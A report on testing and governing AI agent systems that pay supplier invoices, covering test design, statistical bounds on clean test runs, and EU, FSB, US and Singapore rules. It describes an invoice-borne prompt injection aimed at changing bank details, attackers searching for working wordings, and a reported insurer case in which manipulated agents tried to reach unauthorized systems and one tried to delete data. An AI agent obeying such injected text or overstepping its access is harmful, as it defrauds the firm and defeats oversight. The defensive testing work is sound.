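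A unit test runs one piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. The gate described earlier has eleven conditions that lead to a refusal, from an expired token to an empty bank account. Each needs a test request that triggers only that condition, because otherwise another check could refuse the request and hide a fault. Testers should also try the boundaries. If the company owes £18,400 on an order, the gate should allow a payment of £18,400 and refuse one of £18,400.01. Two simultaneous requests for the same order should produce only one payment, and this test needs thousands of repeats because the timing varies.

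The testers then use mutation testing to check the tests themselves. They delete one of the eleven conditions at a time and confirm that at least one test fails. If every test still passes with the payee check deleted, for example, no test covers that check.

A script should make the forbidden calls for the access attempts, because a model may decline to try. If a tester asks the intake agent to pay somebody and it refuses, the company still doesn't know whether the payment tool would have accepted the call. The script tries the six message links that no agent should use, expired tokens, tokens for other orders, and the records of the 2,999 suppliers that a given invoice doesn't involve. The testers then try the indirect route, with an invoice containing an instruction for the records agent to change a bank account.

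DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case from the Board's final report. A large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to reach unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. Such an attempt counts as a failure of the model's training, but the access test fails only if the system lets the agent in. The company should record both results, because frequent attempts mean that it is relying heavily on the access controls.

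The fault tests cover the six controls in the earlier table of failures: the identity service, gate, injection detector, shared counter, reviewers and log. Each can fail in five ways: no answer, an error, a slow answer, an empty answer or an out-of-date answer. That makes 30 combinations. For a human reviewer, an out-of-date answer would be an approval of an earlier version of the payment. Testing each combination with ten invoices, some of them forged, takes 300 runs. The company should then break the controls two at a time, which adds 15 pairs.

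Empty and out-of-date answers are the most important to test, because no component reports an error. JPMorganChase also suggests checking whether an agent recognizes degraded conditions, avoids repeated retries, passes the problem to a person and enters a controlled failure mode. In the invoice system, ordinary code should start the controlled failure mode, but the other three behaviors affect how much trouble an outage causes.

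The stop exercise is probably the test that firms most need to run, given the worries bankers expressed in the Wolters Kluwer survey. It should begin with a retry in the queue, an extra copy of the records agent and a payment in transit. The bank needs to take part by cancelling a test credential as it would a real one. The company should report the slowest time for each step, because an average can hide a long delay, such as when nobody answers the phone at night.

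The informed attack should involve people who didn't build the system. Some start as outsiders who can only send invoices and emails. Others start in control of an agent and choose its tool calls themselves, as Muruaga did in the tests of Bounded Agents. This second approach shows how much damage a successful injection could cause, regardless of how well the current model resists injections.

The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests testing how agents interact with other agents, both before and after deployment. It also describes a scenario from a British library of resilience exercises, in which an attacker uses AI agents to bypass a firm's controls, create fake staff accounts and commit crimes through them. In the invoice system, one of these accounts might belong to a fake reviewer who approves payments. The company should keep every successful attack as a permanent test after fixing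 the flaw it exploited.

### How much 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the company runs 300 invoices and no control fails. If p is the true share of payments on which a control fails, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 tests, the bound is 0.99%. If the true rate were higher, the company would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Although the true rate may well be zero, the tests can't rule out 0.99%, which would be about 40 of the 4,000 daily payments.

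| Independent tests, no failures | 95% upper bound | Payments a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 40 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 4 |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 1 |

The company makes about a million payments in 250 working days, so showing that a control fails at most once a year would take about 3 million tests without a failure. The gate could probably run that many overnight, because it is fast and calls no model. Running 3 million invoices through four agents would be far too expensive, which is another reason to put the most important checks in ordinary code.

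One failure in 300 raises the bound to 1.57%, or 63 payments a day. After fixing the fault, the company needs to test a fresh batch instead of rerunning that invoice and reporting 300 out of 300. It also has to report the batches that failed. With a true failure rate of 1%, a batch of 300 has no failures 4.9% of the time, so a company that tests ten batches has about a 40% chance that at least one will have no failures, even if it never fixes anything.

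The formula also assumes that the tests are independent. The 300 fault runs are 30 combinations with ten invoices each. If all ten invoices in a combination always pass or fail together, the company has only 30 independent tests, and the bound rises to 9.5%, or 380 payments a day. The true figure is probably in between. When no run has failed, the results can't show how closely the runs are linked, so counting combinations rather than runs is more cautious. The same problem affects 300 forged invoices that a model wrote by rephrasing 30 originals.

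The figure of 40 a day applies only if the 300 test invoices resemble the daily mix. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no forgeries, so the company should test forgeries as a separate group. If 300 forged invoices produced no failures, the bound would be about 1% of forged invoices rather than 1% of all payments.

None of this covers an attacker who adapts, because the calculation treats each invoice as a random draw, while an attacker searches for a wording that works. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets a forged invoice past the agents and the gate. A test of 300 random wordings would miss it 97% of the time. Once the attacker finds that wording, they will use it in every invoice, and the controls will fail on close to 100% of them.

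When the informed attack fails, the result is therefore hard to express as a percentage, so it is more useful to report what the testers knew, how many hours and attempts they had, and how far they got. A manager can compare even a limited finding, such as "Two people with the source code failed in 160 hours", with what a criminal would gain. The company should also assume that somebody will eventually succeed, and check that the caps would limit the loss to an amount it can bear.

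Stop exercises are too rare to provide strong statistical evidence. Even if ten in a row finish within the time limit, the 95% upper bound on the share that would miss it is 26%. The company can automate the steps that involve no people, such as closing the gate and revoking tokens, and run them every week. After a year without a miss, the upper bound for those steps would be 5.6%.

### When to test again

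A clean result belongs to the version that the company tested. If the model changes every month, twelve clean batches of 300 don't add up to 3,600 tests of the current system. How much to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Gate code, a rule or a limit | Unit tests; faults involving the gate |
| A tool, permission or link between agents | The data map; access attempts; informed attack on the new route |
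| Model, prompt or the software that runs the agents | Access attempts through the model; injected faults; a fresh batch of invoices; a shorter informed attack |
| Identity service, database, log or bank interface | Faults involving that component; the timed stop |
| An incident or a near miss | The test that should have caught it, and a new one based on what happened |

The gate's unit tests remain valid after a model update because the gate contains no model. But the update can change how agents respond to a refusal, what they include in messages and how often they retry. The company should run the new version on live invoices without letting it pay anyone, and compare its proposals with the old version's.

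An outside provider may change a model without changing its name, or add a feature to a tool, without announcing the update. The June draft from the Financial Stability Board mentions banks whose contracts require vendors to notify them of changes, and which watch vendors' release notes for new AI features. The company can also run the same 20 test invoices every day. If an update makes the system mishandle 5% of invoices, and the test set is a fair sample, there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will reveal the problem.

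Even with no known change, the full set deserves an annual run, like the brokers' reviews under SEC Rule 15c3-5.

### Binding rules in December 2026

Most financial regulation applies to a bank but not to a manufacturer that uses the same four agents only to pay its own suppliers. Few of the rules that apply to the bank mention agents.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, payment companies and most other financial firms. It covers information technology in general, with no exception for agents. Firms must manage technology risks, report major incidents, keep a register of their technology suppliers and plan how to leave the important ones. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a year. Authorities also select larger firms for threat-led penetration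 testing, usually every three years, in which testers imitate real attacks on live systems.

If a bank's payment agents support a critical function, the fault tests and the stop exercise fit well into DORA's annual testing. The informed attack resembles a threat-led test, but running it on a copy of the system wouldn't replace that test. In June the Financial Stability Board saw potential in adding AI scenarios to threat-led tests, but wanted more work on the ethical, legal and practical problems first.

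The EU's AI Act is also binding, but its duties for high-risk systems haven't started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The listed uses include judging individuals' creditworthiness and setting prices for their life or health insurance, but not paying invoices. A bank whose agents help decide on personal loans will need risk management, logs, human oversight, and evidence of accuracy and security. The postponement gives it another year to collect that evidence, but DORA already applies to the same system.

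### Guidance from the Financial Stability Board, the US and Singapore

The Financial Stability Board published the final version of its 12 non-binding sound practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT reports that four cover governance across the firm: strategy, accountability, risk management and the ability to adapt. The other eight cover risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers. Larger firms and critical uses may need more extensive safeguards than smaller firms or low-risk uses.

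The Board strengthened its recommendations on agents after the consultation. According to Reuters, it wants more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses, along with the approval triggers described earlier, and asks firms to recognize that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Its practice on human oversight bases the amount of supervision on an application's risk, complexity and autonomy. Its practice on cyber security covers AI-specific threats and includes testing, security controls and sharing information with other firms.

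For the invoice system, this means the company should be able to explain why human review is triggered at £50,000 and not £500,000. The June draft was more detailed, with examples such as requiring two approvals for large transactions and giving agents no direct access to payment systems. Those examples can help with design, but a firm that wants to show it follows the practices should work from the October text.

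Voluntary practices can still affect an inspection. Supervisors may come to use them to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations, according to *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, a note on the draft by the law firm Linklaters.

In 2026, the Federal Reserve and other US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in a document known as SR 26-2. The guidance excludes agentic AI, but the regulators still expect banks to govern their agents. A bank therefore can't use SR 26-2 as a checklist for the invoice system or treat the exclusion as permission to skip validation. A conventional fraud-scoring model that an agent calls as a tool would presumably stay in scope.

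Extending the usual approach to agents would leave a gap in any case. Ramasamy, in an individual response to the Board's consultation, notes that banks list, validate and assign owners to models one at a time, so risks that arise between chained AI components don't clearly belong to any one model's validation or owner. In the forged invoice example, the intake agent and the planning agent could each pass validation but still pay a criminal when they work together. One person needs to own the whole chain, and the tests need to run through all four agents.

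In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management that explicitly include AI agents. Under the proposal, financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it, and match the controls to the rating. The authority's guidelines aren't legally binding, but how well a firm follows them can affect how the authority assesses the firm's risk.

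In the UK, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervisory work and its AI testing programmes.

### Whether the rules should be more specific

Financial firms mostly want to keep the guidance general. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026) asked the Board in July for a principles-based, technology-neutral approach and warned against turning the practices or case studies into prescriptive rules. JPMorganChase prefers illustrative practices to fixed technical requirements. It argues that agents differ too much in abilities, access and autonomy for one set of controls to suit them all, and that many of the controls are still new.

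Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk AI. She also chairs the Board committee that handled the consultation.

The objection has some force. A regulator writing detailed rules two years ago might well have required an injection detector. Hempel and colleagues' comparison suggests that this would have been a poor choice, and firms would have had to keep paying for the detector while better designs appeared. An agent that only drafts meeting notes also doesn't need a nine-minute plan for cancelling a bank credential.

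But general principles leave firms a lot of room to judge their own compliance. The consulting firm RGP's *Response to Consultation* criticizes the draft for describing risks mostly in generalized bullet points that leave "significant interpretive work to the reader". A bank could say that it has proportionate oversight without ever testing what happens when its gate is off. Even JPMorganChase wants minimum controls and more transparency from technology suppliers, because a bank can't validate systems it can't inspect. Supervisors could use the same argument to ask for minimum controls and more transparency from banks.

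A rule can specify the result and leave the method open. Devin, another individual respondent, proposed that a firm should be able to show why relying on an AI output or action was justified at the point of decision, without the regulator prescribing any design. SEC Rule 15c3-5 already works somewhat like this, since it requires limits but lets brokers choose the numbers. A similar rule for agents that move money might require firms to show by testing that no payment goes out when a required check is unavailable. Such a requirement seems a better candidate for a binding rule than any particular technology. It wouldn't be enough by itself, since Knight Capital was already subject to the SEC's rule when its program ran out of control.

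### What a reviewer should request

An internal auditor or a supervisor could ask for the following documents. The right-hand column is there because a firm can have all of them and still have weak controls.

| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Inventory and data map | They come from the running configuration, and a planted account number didn't turn up anywhere else |
| Each agent's permissions | A script tried the forbidden calls, and the receiving systems refused them |
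| Ranked list of actions | Changes to bank details are near the top |
| Gate code and unit tests | At least one test fails when somebody removes a check |
| Execution limits | Each has an owner, a reason, a review date and a calculation of the largest possible loss |
| Fault-test results | They cover every control, include empty and out-of-date answers, and come from the ledger |
| Stop-exercise record | It gives the slowest times, the bank's confirmation and the reconciliation |
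| Informed-attack report | It states what the testers knew, how long they had, what worked and what the firm changed |
| Test statistics | They include failed batches, and count related tests as a group |
| Human review records | They show the time per review and how many planted bad payments the reviewers caught |
| Blocked work | The firm counts valid payments that it refused or delayed, and nobody bypasses the gate to avoid them |
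| Change history | Every new model, prompt, tool and rule has a date and a matching retest |
| Supplier contracts | They require notice of changes, allow audits and include a workable exit plan |
| Accountable person | Someone by name owns the whole chain of agents and has the authority to stop it |
| One payment, chosen by the reviewer | Staff can trace it from the bank's reference to the original invoice while the reviewer watches |
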